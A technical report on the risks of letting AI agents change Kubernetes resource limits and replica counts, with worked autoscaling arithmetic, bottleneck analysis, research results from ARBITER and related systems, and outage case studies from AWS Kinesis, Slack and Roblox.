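# Risks of giving AI agents control over resource limits and autoscaling in production systems

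## How capacity is set in a running service, and what an AI agent adds

Autoscaling automatically adjusts the computing capacity of a running service, meaning how many copies of a program run at once and how much processor time and memory each copy may use. Simple formulas have done this for years, but cloud vendors and researchers are now giving the same controls to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that investigate a problem and then act on it. Mistakes affect users quickly because the service is in use while its capacity changes. Too little capacity slows or crashes the service, while too much costs money and can push extra load onto another part of the system that was already under strain.

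Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running such services, is open-source software that runs containerised programs (programs packaged with the files they depend on) across a cluster of machines. An operator writes a description of the state the cluster should be in, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the cluster to match it. Changing capacity mostly means changing a few numbers in that description, which is partly why this is so easy to hand over to software.

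### One small web service

Suppose an online shop runs its checkout on Kubernetes. The smallest unit Kubernetes runs is a pod, which here holds one container running a copy of the checkout program. The shop spreads its customers across four identical pods, so its replica count is four. Each container has a CPU request of 250m, a CPU limit of 500m, a memory request of 256 MiB and a memory limit of 512 MiB. The "m" stands for millicore, a thousandth of a processor core, so 500m is half a core.

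A request in this sense is a reservation, unrelated to the requests that customers' browsers send. When Kubernetes looks for a machine (a node) to hold a new pod, it adds up the requests of the pods already there and rejects the node if the new pod's request would not fit. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, it can reject a node that is almost idle, because the load may rise later in the day. A four-core node therefore has CPU room for at most sixteen checkout pods, whether or not they are busy. The CPU request also acts as a weight on a crowded node, so containers with larger requests get more processor time.

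What happens when a container reaches its limit depends on the resource. Linux enforces a CPU limit by counting processor time in short periods, by default 100 ms long. A limit of 500m allows the checkout container 50 ms of processor time in each period. Once the container has used that, the kernel pauses it until the next period begins, which engineers call throttling. A page that needs 80 ms of computation runs for 50 ms, waits for 50 ms, runs for another 30 ms, and arrives after 130 ms. Four threads working at once use up the 50 ms in 12.5 ms, and the whole container is then paused for the other 87.5 ms. Throttling doesn't crash the container, and average CPU use over a minute may still look well below the limit, because quiet periods offset the ones in which the container reached it.

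Memory is hard to ration this way, so Linux enforces memory limits by killing processes. Kubernetes describes this enforcement as reactive: a container that exceeds its memory limit may keep running for a while, but when the kernel intervenes, it typically stops a process inside the container. If that is the main process, Kubernetes normally restarts the container, and customers lose whatever they were doing on it. Version 1.37, released in August (Kubernetes, 2026), enables by default a feature that can slow a container's memory use before it reaches the hard limit. The feature's default settings are meant to avoid slowing existing workloads unexpectedly, so operators who want the throttling have to configure it. For most services, a memory limit that is too low therefore still causes restarts, rather than the slowness caused by a low CPU limit.

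Whether four pods of this size are enough depends on how well they serve customers. Operators judge this with a service-level objective (SLO), a stated target for what users experience, such as 99% of page loads answered within 300 ms. The matching measurement is p99 latency, the response time that 99% of requests do not exceed. If the shop serves 10,000 page loads in a minute, the slowest hundred take longer than the p99, and an average would largely hide them. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026), a research system from the University of Toronto for repairing slow services on Kubernetes, uses this kind of target. In one of its test cases, the p99 was supposed to stay below 300 ms but was 504 ms.

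### The rules that already adjust these numbers

The best-known autoscaler is the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA), which ships with Kubernetes and changes the replica count. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives its central formula:

$$\text{desired replicas} = \left\lceil \text{current replicas} \times \frac{\text{current metric}}{\text{target metric}} \right\rceil$$

The half-brackets mean "round up". Suppose the shop sets a target of 60% CPU utilisation, and its four pods are using 200m each on average. The HPA measures utilisation against the request, so 200m out of 250m is 80%. The formula gives 4 × 80 / 60 = 5.33, which rounds up to 6, and the HPA adds two pods. If the traffic stays the same, the 800m of total work now spreads over six pods at about 133m each, or 53%. Run again, the formula returns 6 and the count stays put. (Since the percentage depends on the request, anything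 that alters the request also alters what the HPA computes, which is one way that two controllers come to interfere with each other.)

Several rules limit how the HPA applies the formula. By default, it runs every 15 seconds and does nothing while the ratio of current to target is within 10% of one. When scaling up, the default settings let it double the replica count or add four pods in 15 seconds, whichever is more. It scales down more slowly, using the highest count it computed in the last five minutes. If some pods report no metrics, it counts them as idle when it is about to add pods and as fully on target when it is about to remove them, so missing data always makes the change smaller. Engineers can look up these rules beforehand, and because the rules are in the code, they apply the same way in production as in testing.

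An operator can have the HPA scale on signals other than CPU, such as queue length, customer requests per second, or in principle latency. In version 1.37 it can also, by default, reduce a service to zero pods when a signal such as an empty queue shows there is no work. Whatever the signal, the HPA's output is a replica count. It also averages across pods, so some can be overloaded while others have little to do, according to the documentation of Gardener, an open-source project for managing Kubernetes clusters.

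The Vertical Pod Autoscaler (VPA), an add-on, resizes pods without changing their number. It tracks the pods' CPU and memory usage, giving more weight to recent data, and recommends a request for all of them. According to Gardener, the default CPU recommendation covers 90% of observed usage and adds a 15% safety margin. If the checkout pods use 300m or less 90% of the time, the recommended request is 345m. By default, the VPA also scales the limit in proportion, so the shop's limit, which is twice the request, rises from 500m to 690m. Operators can also run the VPA in a mode that computes recommendations without applying them.

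Both autoscalers depend on having machines to run the pods. If the two new checkout pods don't fit on any existing node, they stay pending until a node autoscaler, such as the Cluster Autoscaler, adds machines. Adding a machine takes longer than starting a pod, and machines account for much of the bill.

### How a change reaches a running pod

To change the number of replicas, Kubernetes starts or stops pods. Changing the CPU or memory settings of a pod that was already serving customers used to require deleting it and creating another, because those settings were fixed for the life of the pod. In December 2025, with version 1.35, Kubernetes (2025) declared in-place resizing stable, more than six years after its developers first proposed it. The operator, or a program acting for one, now writes the desired values into the pod's specification. Kubernetes tries to apply them to the running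 container and separately reports the values the container actually has.

Kubernetes may accept a resize without applying it for some time. If the node has no room for a larger pod, Kubernetes marks the resize as deferred and tries again later. Version 1.37 has an experimental option, off by default, to remove lower-priority pods from the node to make room. Each container has a policy that decides whether a new size applies live or through a restart, and this is still the case when resizing whole pods in version 1.36 (Kubernetes, 2026). Lowering a memory limit can get a container killed. Kubernetes first checks that current use is below the new limit, but the check is best-effort and not guaranteed to prevent this. Java and Python programs cannot yet take up a new memory size without restarting.

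The older route is still in use. The CPU resize in ARBITER edits the template from which Kubernetes creates a service's pods, which makes Kubernetes replace them. A "resize" can therefore restart the service with one tool but not with another.

### Four kinds of controller

The HPA and the VPA follow fixed rules that people wrote in advance, so the same measurements always produce the same setting.

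A learned autoscaler replaces the written rule with one found by reinforcement learning. During training, the program tries different settings and receives a score, which typically rises when the service meets its SLO and falls as the service uses more resources. Over many trials, the program shifts toward settings that score well. One example is FIRM, a research system that Habibi and Leon-Garcia take as a precedent, which finds the services that are delaying a customer's request and adjusts their resources individually. A controller like this can pick up relationships that nobody would think to write into a formula, but it still takes in numbers and outputs numbers, and it has only the inputs and actions its designers gave it.

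Language models are used in two different arrangements. In the more confined one, the model proposes a single action and has no access to the cluster. ARBITER works this way when it uses a model at all. Software assembles a structured summary of the incident, with the breached SLO, the path the slow requests took, CPU figures, the placement of pods on nodes, recent changes, and a list of permitted actions. The model reads the summary once and returns one typed action, meaning a proposal in a fixed format with named parameters. It can propose adding a replica, changing a CPU setting, evicting a pod from a crowded node, or rolling back a recent release. Only a separate executor, which is ordinary software with no model in it, has permission to make changes, and it checks the proposal first.

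Habibi and Leon-Garcia designed ARBITER so that its planner can be either a language model or a set of hand-written rules, and they used rules in their main live experiments. They tested language models mostly by replaying recorded incidents, and also in one live set-up where every plan needed approval. A good result for ARBITER therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a language model performed well.

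The other arrangement is the tool-using agent. The model issues commands, reads the output, and decides what to do next, possibly dozens of times in one incident. It has credentials for the live system and can do whatever those credentials and the vendor's own restrictions allow. The same model could be used in either arrangement, with the same judgement, but as a tool-using agent it may send a bad idea straight to the cluster as a command rather than to the executor as a proposal.

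### What the model can see, and what it can choose

Both language-model arrangements offer two things that the HPA lacks. The first is a wider range of evidence. A model can read logs, which are the messages a program writes as it runs; traces, which record the path of a single customer request through the services and the time spent in each; and the history of recent changes. Not every system uses all of these. The version of ARBITER that Habibi and Leon-Garcia evaluated uses traces and recent changes but not logs.

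The 504 ms case shows how the extra evidence helps. CPU use on the node was below 10%, but the summary also recorded that someone had switched the service to a new version of its program 15 seconds earlier. The researchers had planted that version, which made customers wait without using more CPU. An autoscaler with a CPU target would not detect the problem. An HPA given the latency figure would detect the breach, but it could only add more copies of the faulty version.

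The other advantage is the choice among remedies. The right action in this case was to roll back the release, which an autoscaler can't do by changing the replica count. Habibi and Leon-Garcia argue that the same p99 breach can require different and sometimes mutually exclusive actions, depending on the cause. A controller that can choose among several remedies can handle such a case correctly, but it can also make mistakes that the HPA can't, such as rolling back a healthy release.

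None of this strictly needs a language model. The hand-written planner in ARBITER also detects a recent release, by checking whether the program's version changed within the last 240 seconds. A language model adds some ability to handle combinations of evidence that nobody wrote a rule for, and tests have to establish how reliable that ability is.

### Which products can change capacity now

Vendors use "agent" both for tools that only recommend changes and for tools that carry them out, so this section judges each product by its documented capabilities as of December 2026.

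Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can change capacity. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.) According to Microsoft, the agent can execute any action available through the Azure command line, and it may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and scaling it up in another. The command line includes `az vm resize`, which changes the size of a virtual machine, and `az containerapp update`, which can change a container's CPU and memory and the bounds on its replica count. Another command passes instructions to a managed Kubernetes cluster, so the agent should also be able to change pod limits and replica counts there if its permissions allow. By default, a person approves each infrastructure change, but Microsoft also offers a mode in which the agent acts without waiting for approval.

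Amazon's counterpart, AWS Ops Agent, was called AWS DevOps Agent until recently, and parts of the documentation still use the old name. For most of its existence, it investigated and advised. AWS's *Document history* dates the first page on "directed actions", which are changes the agent itself makes to a customer's systems, to 25 August 2026. It dates the pages on running a mitigation plan in stages, with rollback, to 2 December. AWS now says the agent acts on infrastructure from such plans and from chat, once an operator has approved the operation.

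It is less clear whether this extends to capacity. The feature list includes capacity examples: more write capacity for a throttled database, a higher concurrency limit for a function that cannot keep up, and an HPA for a service whose traffic all queues at a single pod. But AWS describes each of these as something the agent "may recommend". Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tried the feature three days after it appeared and found that the standard permission policy allows almost everything outside identity and account management. However, the agent can run only operations on a list that AWS maintains. When Takayama had it repair two broken network set-ups, it added a missing network route but could not make a firewall rule change that the policy permitted, because the operation was not on the list. Takayama did not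 try a capacity change. On this evidence, the AWS agent can now change live infrastructure, but an operator who wants it to change capacity should check the particular operation before relying on it.

The documented access inside a Kubernetes cluster is narrower still. For clusters on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, AWS describes a set-up that gives the agent read access to the cluster's objects, pod logs and events. The agent may still be able to change capacity through the code repository. On 20 November AWS documented expanded directed actions on GitHub and GitLab, where many teams keep the files that declare their replica counts and limits. If an agent can edit these files and the team's tooling applies edits automatically, the agent can change capacity without acting on the cluster directly.

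Unlike either of these general-purpose agents, specialised optimisation tools exist only to change capacity. *Autonomous orchestration helps Kubernetes keep up with AI agents* (Anthony, 2026) reports on one of them, a platform from ScaleOps that adjusts resource allocations, replica counts and the placement of pods on nodes in real time. Yodar Shafrir, the company's chief executive, says it learns from historical patterns, which sounds closer to a learned autoscaler than to a language model with tools. The company says the platform cuts cloud costs by 70% to 80%, a vendor's figure given without a method. Shafrir says customers such as Adobe and Salesforce first ran the platform in read-only mode on their hardest environments.

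## Ineffective scaling: adding capacity that does not relieve the bottleneck

Scaling is ineffective when a controller adds capacity correctly and the new pods run as intended, but they do not relieve the bottleneck, which is the component that limits the throughput of the whole system. For example, if the database behind a checkout service is at capacity, adding checkout pods will not fix the problem. Scaling by the wrong amount is a different mistake. If the service needs seven pods and the controller has started five, adding two more will fix it.

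An agent with a choice of remedies can avoid this mistake, but only if it works out where the bottleneck is.

### The bottleneck rule

Suppose every customer request has to pass through $k$ components, and component $i$ can handle at most $C_i$ requests per second. If customers send $D$ requests per second, the throughput $X$ obeys

$$X \le \min(D, C_1, C_2, \dots, C_k)$$

Raising any capacity other than the smallest does not change this bound. If one page load uses a component several times, that component's capacity in page loads is its total capacity divided by the number of uses. For example, a database that answers 400 queries per second supports only 200 page loads per second if each load needs two queries. To save effort, AutoSLO, the autoscaler described in *Genetic Programming for Self-Adaptive Auto-Scaling of Microservices* (2026), adjusts only the bottleneck services, on the grounds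 that scaling the others typically does little for the SLO.

Suppose each replica of a service can serve 50 requests per second, the database can serve 400 in total, and customers are sending 600. Going from eight replicas to twelve would not increase the number of requests served, even though the eight are at full capacity and adding more looks sensible. It would raise the web tier's capacity from 400 to 600, but the database would still serve only 400, and the other 200 requests each second would still wait or fail.

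The pods' own metrics still improve. The 400 successful requests are now spread over twelve pods, about 33 each, so a pod that was fully busy is now about two-thirds busy. A controller that evaluates scaling by CPU use would record this as a success.

Adding replicas can also do harm. Suppose each replica keeps 20 connections open to a database that accepts at most 200. Eight replicas hold 160 connections. Twelve would need 240, so the first ten take all 200 and the last two get none. If demand then drops to 360 requests per second, which the original eight replicas could handle, each of the twelve receives 30, and the two without connections fail a total of 60 requests per second. A health check that tests the database connection before a replica receives traffic would prevent those failures, but any other program that needs the same database would still be unable to connect.

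A failure at AWS had a similar mechanism. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020), each front-end server of Kinesis, a data-streaming service, kept an operating-system thread for every other front-end server. Engineers added what AWS calls a relatively small amount of capacity. As the existing servers detected the new ones and opened threads to them, every server in the fleet exceeded the operating system's thread limit and could no longer route requests correctly. Alarms began at 5:15 in the morning, engineers confirmed the cause at 9:39, and the service recovered fully at 10:23 that night. Besides removing the new servers, the team had to restart many thousands of old ones at a few hundred an hour. AWS's immediate remedy was to use fewer, larger servers. AWS doesn't say that Kinesis was short of capacity beforehand, so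 the incident illustrates the side effect of adding capacity in the database example, but not the choice of the wrong remedy.

### Faults that look like a shortage of capacity

Slow responses and growing queues are what a real shortage looks like, but several other faults produce them too.

A faulty release is the easiest cause to recognise if the controller has access to recent changes. Latency jumps right after the release while traffic stays level, and any pods still running the old version stay fast. If the new code wastes processor time, CPU use per customer request also jumps, whereas in a traffic surge it stays roughly constant.

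A slow downstream service is harder to spot, because the service that calls it can appear to be the overloaded one. *An Open-Source Benchmark Suite for Cloud and IoT Microservices* (2019), the paper that introduced the DeathStarBench test applications, demonstrates this with a web server and a cache whose connections could each carry only one request at a time. The cache was not saturated, but requests queued behind it, and the web server was so busy waiting that it looked saturated. An autoscaler that responds to utilisation would add web servers. In the experiment this did not solve the problem, and the paper warns that it can make it worse by letting in more traffic. Measuring where the time goes can reveal the problem, because the caller spends most of each request waiting for a reply and does little work of its own.

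Adding pods can help when the downstream component they call is slow, but not when it is already at capacity. A pod that handles ten requests at once, each taking 200 ms, serves 50 per second. If a network fault stretches each request to 800 ms, the pod serves 12.5 per second and its processor is mostly idle. Four times as many pods would restore the throughput, as long as whatever they are waiting for can handle more requests at once.

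During an outage on 4 January 2021, an overloaded part of Slack's AWS network dropped packets, so threads on its web servers spent longer waiting and CPU use fell (Slack, 2021). The autoscaler, which watched both CPU use and the share of busy threads, first removed servers. As more threads became stuck, it tried to add 1,200 servers in 14 minutes. This overwhelmed the internal system that sets up new servers, which hit a Linux limit on open files and an AWS quota. The half-built servers also counted towards the maximum size of the autoscaling group. Yet Slack needed more servers than usual because each was getting less done. Once enough of them worked, the service came back in a degraded state, more than an hour before AWS finished repairing the network. Busy threads combined with falling CPU use are good evidence that the threads are waiting, but they don't show whether more servers will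 help.

A lock, which lets only one thread at a time use shared data, can cap throughput however many processors are available. One DeathStarBench application has a service that processes orders strictly in sequence, which limits scaling at high load. CPU use is a poor guide to whether a lock is the bottleneck, because threads waiting for some locks sleep, while threads waiting for a spin lock use processor time to keep checking it. A profile, which records where in the program the processors spend their time, can distinguish this checking from useful work.

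Roblox lost many hours to ineffective scaling during a 73-hour outage in October 2021 (Roblox, 2022). Consul, the system its services use to find one another, was taking 2 seconds for a typical write instead of under 300 ms. Engineers suspected too much traffic and moved most of the cluster to machines with 128 cores, twice as many as before. Writes still took about 2 seconds, and the engineers later concluded that the larger machines had made the contention worse. Profiles eventually showed that most of the processor time was going to spin locks in a streaming feature, and switching the feature off brought writes back to 300 ms. Roblox had extended that feature to a busy routing service about a day before the trouble began. ARBITER's rules use a 240-second window for recent changes, so they would have missed this one.

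A noisy neighbour is another program on the same machine that takes the processor time a pod needs. The sign of one is that pods on the crowded node are slow while identical pods on other nodes are fine. Raising a pod's CPU request helps it compete for processor time but doesn't remove the neighbour, and a new replica helps only if it is placed on a less busy node.

ARBITER's rules handle this case badly. Habibi and Leon-Garcia replayed a noisy-neighbour incident in which the rules scored adding CPU higher (0.83) than moving the pod by evicting it (0.52), mainly because the scoring penalises evictions. Three Claude models given the same incident all chose eviction. This is only weak evidence in favour of language models, because it comes from a single incident, the researchers wrote the list of neighbouring programs into it by hand, and the models chose eviction only after the researchers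 added a description of that action to the prompt.

When a service depends on an external system with a rate limit, such as a payment provider, adding replicas cannot raise throughput above that limit. The provider usually rejects the excess calls with an explicit "too many requests" error. Some limits show up only as delay. When the DeathStarBench applications ran as short-lived cloud functions that exchanged data through Amazon's S3 storage, latency was considerably higher, mostly because of S3's overhead and rate limiting. Exchanging the data through the memory of other machines removed most of the extra delay.

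If the evidence is ambiguous, a controller can add one replica and measure whether throughput or latency improves for customers. In the database example, adding a ninth replica would have shown that there was no point in going to twelve. ARBITER never adds more than one replica per action, which suits this kind of test, but its rollback monitor checks whether pods are ready, not whether customers are better off, so it would keep a useless replica that starts normally. An agent that skips the measurement can repeat the mistake, like the one in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) that created surplus replicas without improving the state of the service.

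### Finding the bottleneck from traces

Much of the evidence above depends on separating work from waiting, which a trace makes possible. Suppose a page takes 900 ms at the front end. The front end spends 850 ms of that waiting for a timeline service, which spends 50 ms waiting for storage. The front end has the longest total time, but subtracting the time each service spends waiting for the next leaves 50 ms for the front end, 800 ms for the timeline service and 50 ms for storage. The critical path is the chain of calls that determines the total time, so speeding up anything outside it doesn't make the page load faster.

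ARBITER adds up each service's own time along the longest chain of calls and looks up which Kubernetes workload the dominant service belongs to. If that is not the service where the SLO breach appeared, the rules direct the resource change to the downstream service. This method can miss time lost in a queue or on the network, because that time is not part of any service's own work. In one real trace that Habibi and Leon-Garcia print, nearly all the time passes while the front-end server waits for a downstream call, yet the services at the far end do only microseconds of work. A trace can therefore narrow the search for a bottleneck without identifying it.

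Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SLO-Scaler*, locate the bottleneck by a different calculation. Their autoscaler compares each service's p95 latency (the 95% counterpart of the p99) with its own recent average:

$$a_s = \frac{\text{current p95} - \text{average p95}}{\text{standard deviation of p95}}$$

It then simulates many walks through the map of which service calls which, starting at the entry point and favouring called services with high scores. If the front end calls one service with a score of 4 and another with a score of 1, about 80% of the walks go to the first. The service visited most often is taken as the bottleneck. The score reflects how slow a service is compared with its own usual speed, so a service that is always slow doesn't get a high score for that alone.

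Wang and colleagues tested the autoscaler with and without bottleneck localisation on DeathStarBench's social network application, using five worker machines and traffic that tripled for 14 minutes. Without localisation, the average number of replicas rose by 28%, from 3.2 to 4.1, and scaling events rose by 44%, from 36 to 52. SLO violations rose less, from 6.7% to 7.9%, probably because the version without localisation scaled every service, including the bottleneck, so customers still got most of the benefit and the main drawback was wasted capacity. The test covered only this one traffic pattern, and Wang and colleagues don't state how many times they repeated it.

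Dashtbani and Tahvildari (2025), in *Key Considerations for Auto-Scaling*, found a much larger difference when they compared six autoscalers on the login path of a demonstration shop over ten hours. PBScaler, which scales only the bottleneck, broke the 150 ms target 387 times and used 6,928 core-minutes of CPU. The HPA broke it 1,563 times and used 11,754 core-minutes. HEAT, which predicts load from recent trends, used 34,288 core-minutes, almost five times as much as PBScaler, and still broke the target 134,754 times. The six methods differ in more than how they choose what to scale, so these differences can't be attributed to localisation alone.

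The researchers had to write the map of calls between services into PBScaler by hand. In this shop, the front end calls the user service and the cart service separately, so an automatically generated map shows no link between them, even though a login needs both. Adding capacity to the user service alone could overload the cart service, which would move the bottleneck instead of removing it. The front end also reported success when the cart service failed, and because failures return quickly, response times looked excellent. The comparison is therefore better evidence that knowing the bottleneck helps than that software can find it.

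### ARBITER's tests on a live cluster

Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested whether this kind of evidence leads to better actions by planting faults in the same social network application, which has about 25 services, on a four-node cluster. They ran each condition of the main experiments five times. A controller that chose correctly only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five runs about one time in twenty, so five successes out of five are not decisive. The runs also repeat the same planted fault, so they provide little evidence of how ARBITER would handle a variety of incidents.

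In the downstream-fault test, the researchers loaded the processor of the node that ran the timeline service, and the SLO breach appeared at the front end. The HPA was attached to the front end and never acted on the timeline service. ARBITER's rules selected the timeline service in all five runs, as did a language model, Claude Sonnet, whose plans went through the same checks and needed approval. This was not a hard test of the model's judgement, because its input summary included the critical path and a check would have refused a resource change to any other target.

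The language model picked the right service every time, but customers still waited longer than under the HPA, which had picked the wrong one. Median p99 latency was 2.39 seconds with the rules, 3.12 seconds with the HPA and 4.39 seconds with the model. Habibi and Leon-Garcia suggest that the model's result was slower because calling it took about 4.2 seconds, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Even the rules left p99 at about eight times the 300 ms objective from the incident described earlier. One possible reason is that the fault came from competing load on the timeline service's node, and changing the service's resources did not remove that load.

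The placement test went after the source directly. The researchers put a CPU-hungry program beside the front end, sent 800 requests per second, and had ARBITER wait for a spare pod before evicting the affected one. It completed this repair in all five runs, but latency did not clearly improve:

| Condition | Median p99 latency |
|---|---|
| No controller | 136.2 s |
| HPA | 103.2 s |
| Spreading pods across nodes in advance | 101.4 s |
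| ARBITER, resource changes only | 133.8 s |
| ARBITER with eviction | 112.2 s |

The times are so long because the load generator kept sending requests faster than the service could answer them. The HPA condition served 620.1 requests per second and ARBITER with eviction served 560.6, so there was a real shortage of capacity as well as a noisy neighbour, and moving one pod could not fix both. Habibi and Leon-Garcia claim only that the repair ran safely to completion. In a separate supporting run with a noisy neighbour, the HPA's p99 was 103.8 seconds against 69.0 with no controller, the reverse of the order in the table, so small differences between conditions mean little.

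The clearest results come from the two faulty-release tests. The load generator sent 400 requests per second for six minutes, and the front end switched to a bad version after the first minute. The HPA targeted 50% CPU and could scale up to five replicas. ARBITER, using its rules, rolled back the release in all ten runs.

The bad version in the 504 ms case made each request pause without using CPU. The HPA never added copies, and the service averaged 183.2 requests per second, compared with 398.3 with ARBITER's rollback. Because the HPA didn't act, this case is not an example of ineffective scaling. Nobody tested whether five copies of the pausing version would have kept up.

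The other bad version used excessive CPU. This time the HPA scaled the faulty program to five replicas in every run, and the service averaged 399.8 requests per second, the same as with rollback.

### When scaling relieves the symptom

The HPA's response to the CPU-burning release was effective by the definition at the start of this section. The faulty code left the front end short of CPU, the HPA added more, and the service kept up with demand. Habibi and Leon-Garcia still consider it the wrong action, because all five replicas were running the faulty version.

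In another benchmark, where the CPU load has a different source, adding replicas is the valid repair for CPU saturation. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) labels the valid repairs for 302 incidents in a demonstration shop. The researchers inject the CPU load with a fault-testing tool, so there is no bad release to undo. When they carried out a language model's plans on a live cluster, all 36 CPU incidents recovered. They count a repair as successful only if it is valid for the cause and the service returns to health within 75 seconds. The HPA's five faulty replicas might well pass the health check, but adding them would not count as a successful repair if rollback were the labelled one.

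A model can diagnose an incident correctly and still choose the wrong repair. Qi and colleagues found that even models supplied with similar past cases chose an invalid repair for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. However, the standard for a valid repair was strict. A fixed rule that was always given the correct diagnosis still failed on 40.1% of incidents, partly because a valid plan needs details that the diagnosis doesn't contain, such as the exact setting to restore.

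Adding replicas before anyone knows what is wrong can be worthwhile, because customers care whether the page loads. Slack's extra servers helped in this way while the network was still faulty. But the improvement may not last. During the Kinesis failure, the team behind Cognito, Amazon's sign-in service, added capacity so that its servers could hold more undelivered data. According to AWS, this reduced errors at first, but by 7:01 they had risen sharply, and they fell again only after engineers began deploying a change that made Cognito less dependent on Kinesis. In the CPU-burn test, the HPA was already at its maximum of five replicas, so it could not have added more if traffic had risen. Engineers also may not look for the bad release if the alarm clears.

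The equal throughput, an average of 399.8 requests per second over six minutes, shows that the service eventually answered nearly every request, but not that p99 latency met the 300 ms objective. The rollback runs reached the same average even though the fault was live for over a minute in each.

In this test, scaling was the worse choice because a rollback was available, took about 79 seconds and needed no extra capacity. When the cause is unknown, adding a few replicas is a reasonable way to keep the service running, as long as latency improves and the incident stays open. An agent that closes the incident as soon as p99 latency recovers would leave five copies of the faulty program running.

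## Wrong sizes: too little, too much, and settings that cancel each other

An agent can choose the right service to scale and still give it too little or too much capacity, either in the size of each pod or in the number of pods. These settings interact, so one controller may undo a saving that another has just made.

### Too little CPU or memory in each pod

A CPU limit can slow a service down even when it equals the service's average CPU use. *CPU-Limits kill Performance* (Shetty, Shwartz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pod that receives 30 requests per second, each needing 10 ms of processor time. Its average use is 300m, or 30 ms in each 100 ms period, which is enough for three requests. But requests don't arrive evenly. When four arrive in one period, a limit of 300m makes the fourth wait for the next period, where it uses time that later requests need. The queue can last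 for several periods while the processor sits partly idle. In the paper's experiment on a hotel-booking test application, setting a limit this tight on just one of the 19 pods made the whole application's slowest responses take five times as long.

Throttling also distorts the CPU measurements a controller would need to correct it. If a container needs 800m but its limit is 500m, its measured use can't exceed 500m. According to Gardener, this is why the VPA often fails to raise CPU settings when a pod's limits equal its requests. An agent that reads only CPU use can miss the shortage for the same reason, but it could also check Linux's count of the periods in which the container was throttled.

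A program that crashes because its memory limit is too low will crash again after the restart if it needs the same amount of memory, and meanwhile the remaining pods carry its load. A CPU limit can also lead to such crashes. In some of Shetty and colleagues' experiments, throttled requests piled up until the queue exceeded the pod's memory limit. The pod restarted, and the lost capacity caused other pods to hit their own limits.

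The VPA responds to such a crash by recommending about 20% more memory, or 100 MB more if that is larger, according to Google Cloud's *Vertical Pod autoscaling*. A container that is far too small may therefore crash several times before it reaches a workable size. A pod disruption budget, which limits how many pods Kubernetes may take down for planned changes, can block the eviction that would give the pod its larger size. Google Cloud also advises against using its VPA for programs that run on the Java virtual machine, because the VPA has limited visibility into their actual memory use. An agent that sizes Java services from the same usage graphs has the same limitation.

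### Requests that do not match use

A request that is too high reserves CPU that the workload doesn't use. Shetty and colleagues cite an industry report in which more than 65% of Kubernetes workloads used only half the CPU they requested.

An oversized request can also take a working pod out of service. The VPA's documentation warns under *Known limitations* that a recommendation may exceed the size of any node, which leaves the pod pending. It also warns that when the VPA evicts a pod to apply a new size, the replacement isn't guaranteed to start. An agent that raises a struggling pod's request on a nearly full cluster runs the same risk if the change requires replacing the pod.

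If requests are too low, Kubernetes puts too many pods on each machine. A four-core node has CPU room for forty pods that request 100m each. If each pod needs 400m, together they need 16 cores, and they all slow down. Memory requests that are too low have a worse result, because when a node runs short of memory, Kubernetes evicts pods that are using more than they requested. Among pods of equal priority, it starts with those furthest over their requests. Lowering a pod's memory request without reducing its use therefore makes it more likely to be evicted.

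A low request also inflates the utilisation that the HPA computes. Dashtbani and Tahvildari ran a Java shopping-cart service with a request of 100m, a limit of 300m and an HPA target of 50%. A pod running at its limit would therefore show 300% utilisation, six times the target. The service had a burst of high CPU use while starting, so the HPA added replicas even though there were no customers. The new replicas had the same burst, so the HPA added more. Starting many replicas at once also took CPU and memory from neighbouring services. The researchers stopped the HPA from counting the burst by having each pod report itself ready only after the program had finished starting.

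### Too few or too many replicas

With too few replicas, a service may run well until one of them fails. Suppose $n$ pods share the load equally, and each uses a fraction $u$ of the CPU it can actually get. If $f$ of them fail, each survivor has to carry

$$u \times \frac{n}{n-f}$$

If $f$ of $n$ equally loaded pods fail and the rest take over their work, CPU use stays at or below 100% only if it was at most $u = 1 - f/n$ before the failure. When one of ten pods at 80% fails, the other nine rise to 89%, which is high but possible, whereas losing one of four would require 107% from the remaining three. An agent that removes replicas until CPU use looks efficient can remove this margin without visibly affecting latency that day.

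Surplus replicas cost money and take up connections, as in the earlier database example. They can also exhaust a quota. Cloud providers cap the CPUs an account may use in a region, and *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the cap is often a semi-manual process that takes several days. One service's unneeded replicas could therefore use the last of the quota just before another service needs it.

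### A saving that cancels itself

Suppose ten replicas each use 400m of a 500m CPU request, and the HPA has a target CPU utilization of 80%. The service uses 4 cores and reserves 5. A cost-saving agent halves the request to 250m to free 2.5 cores. The pods still use 400m each, which is now 160% of the request, so the HPA doubles the replica count to 20. Each pod then uses 200m, or 80% of its request, and the service again reserves 5 cores.

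| Situation | Replicas | Request per pod | Measured use | CPU reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 500m | 80% | 5 cores |
| Just after the agent's cut | 10 | 250m | 160% | 2.5 cores |
| After the HPA responds | 20 | 250m | 80% | 5 cores |
| Maximum of 12 replicas, limit of 250m | 12 | 250m | 100% | 3 cores |

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If the service needs $D$ cores in total, the target is $t$ and the request is $r$, the HPA settles at about $N = D/(t\,r)$ replicas. The total reservation is

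$$N r = \frac{D}{t}$$

and the request has dropped out. Here it is 4 / 0.8 = 5 cores whatever the agent does to the request, apart from rounding. To reserve less, the agent would have to raise the target or reduce the work.

If each pod also requests 256 MiB of memory, doubling the replicas raises the memory reservation from 2.5 to 5 GiB, so a change meant to save money may increase the bill. Doubling the CPU request instead would make the HPA halve the replica count to five. The service would still reserve 5 cores, but each pod failure would remove a fifth of its capacity instead of a tenth.

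The last row of the table is the dangerous one. If the limit was equal to the request and the agent cuts both to 250m, as the VPA would by default, the maximum of 12 replicas can use only 3 cores in total. Demand is 4 cores, so at least a quarter of the work has to wait or fail.

The HPA's figures understate this shortage. Because the limit caps each pod at 250m, measured use stops at 100% and never reaches 160%. With 12 pods running, the HPA's formula therefore gives 15, but the service needs 20. An engineer who relied on the measured use would conclude that the service is three replicas short instead of eight.

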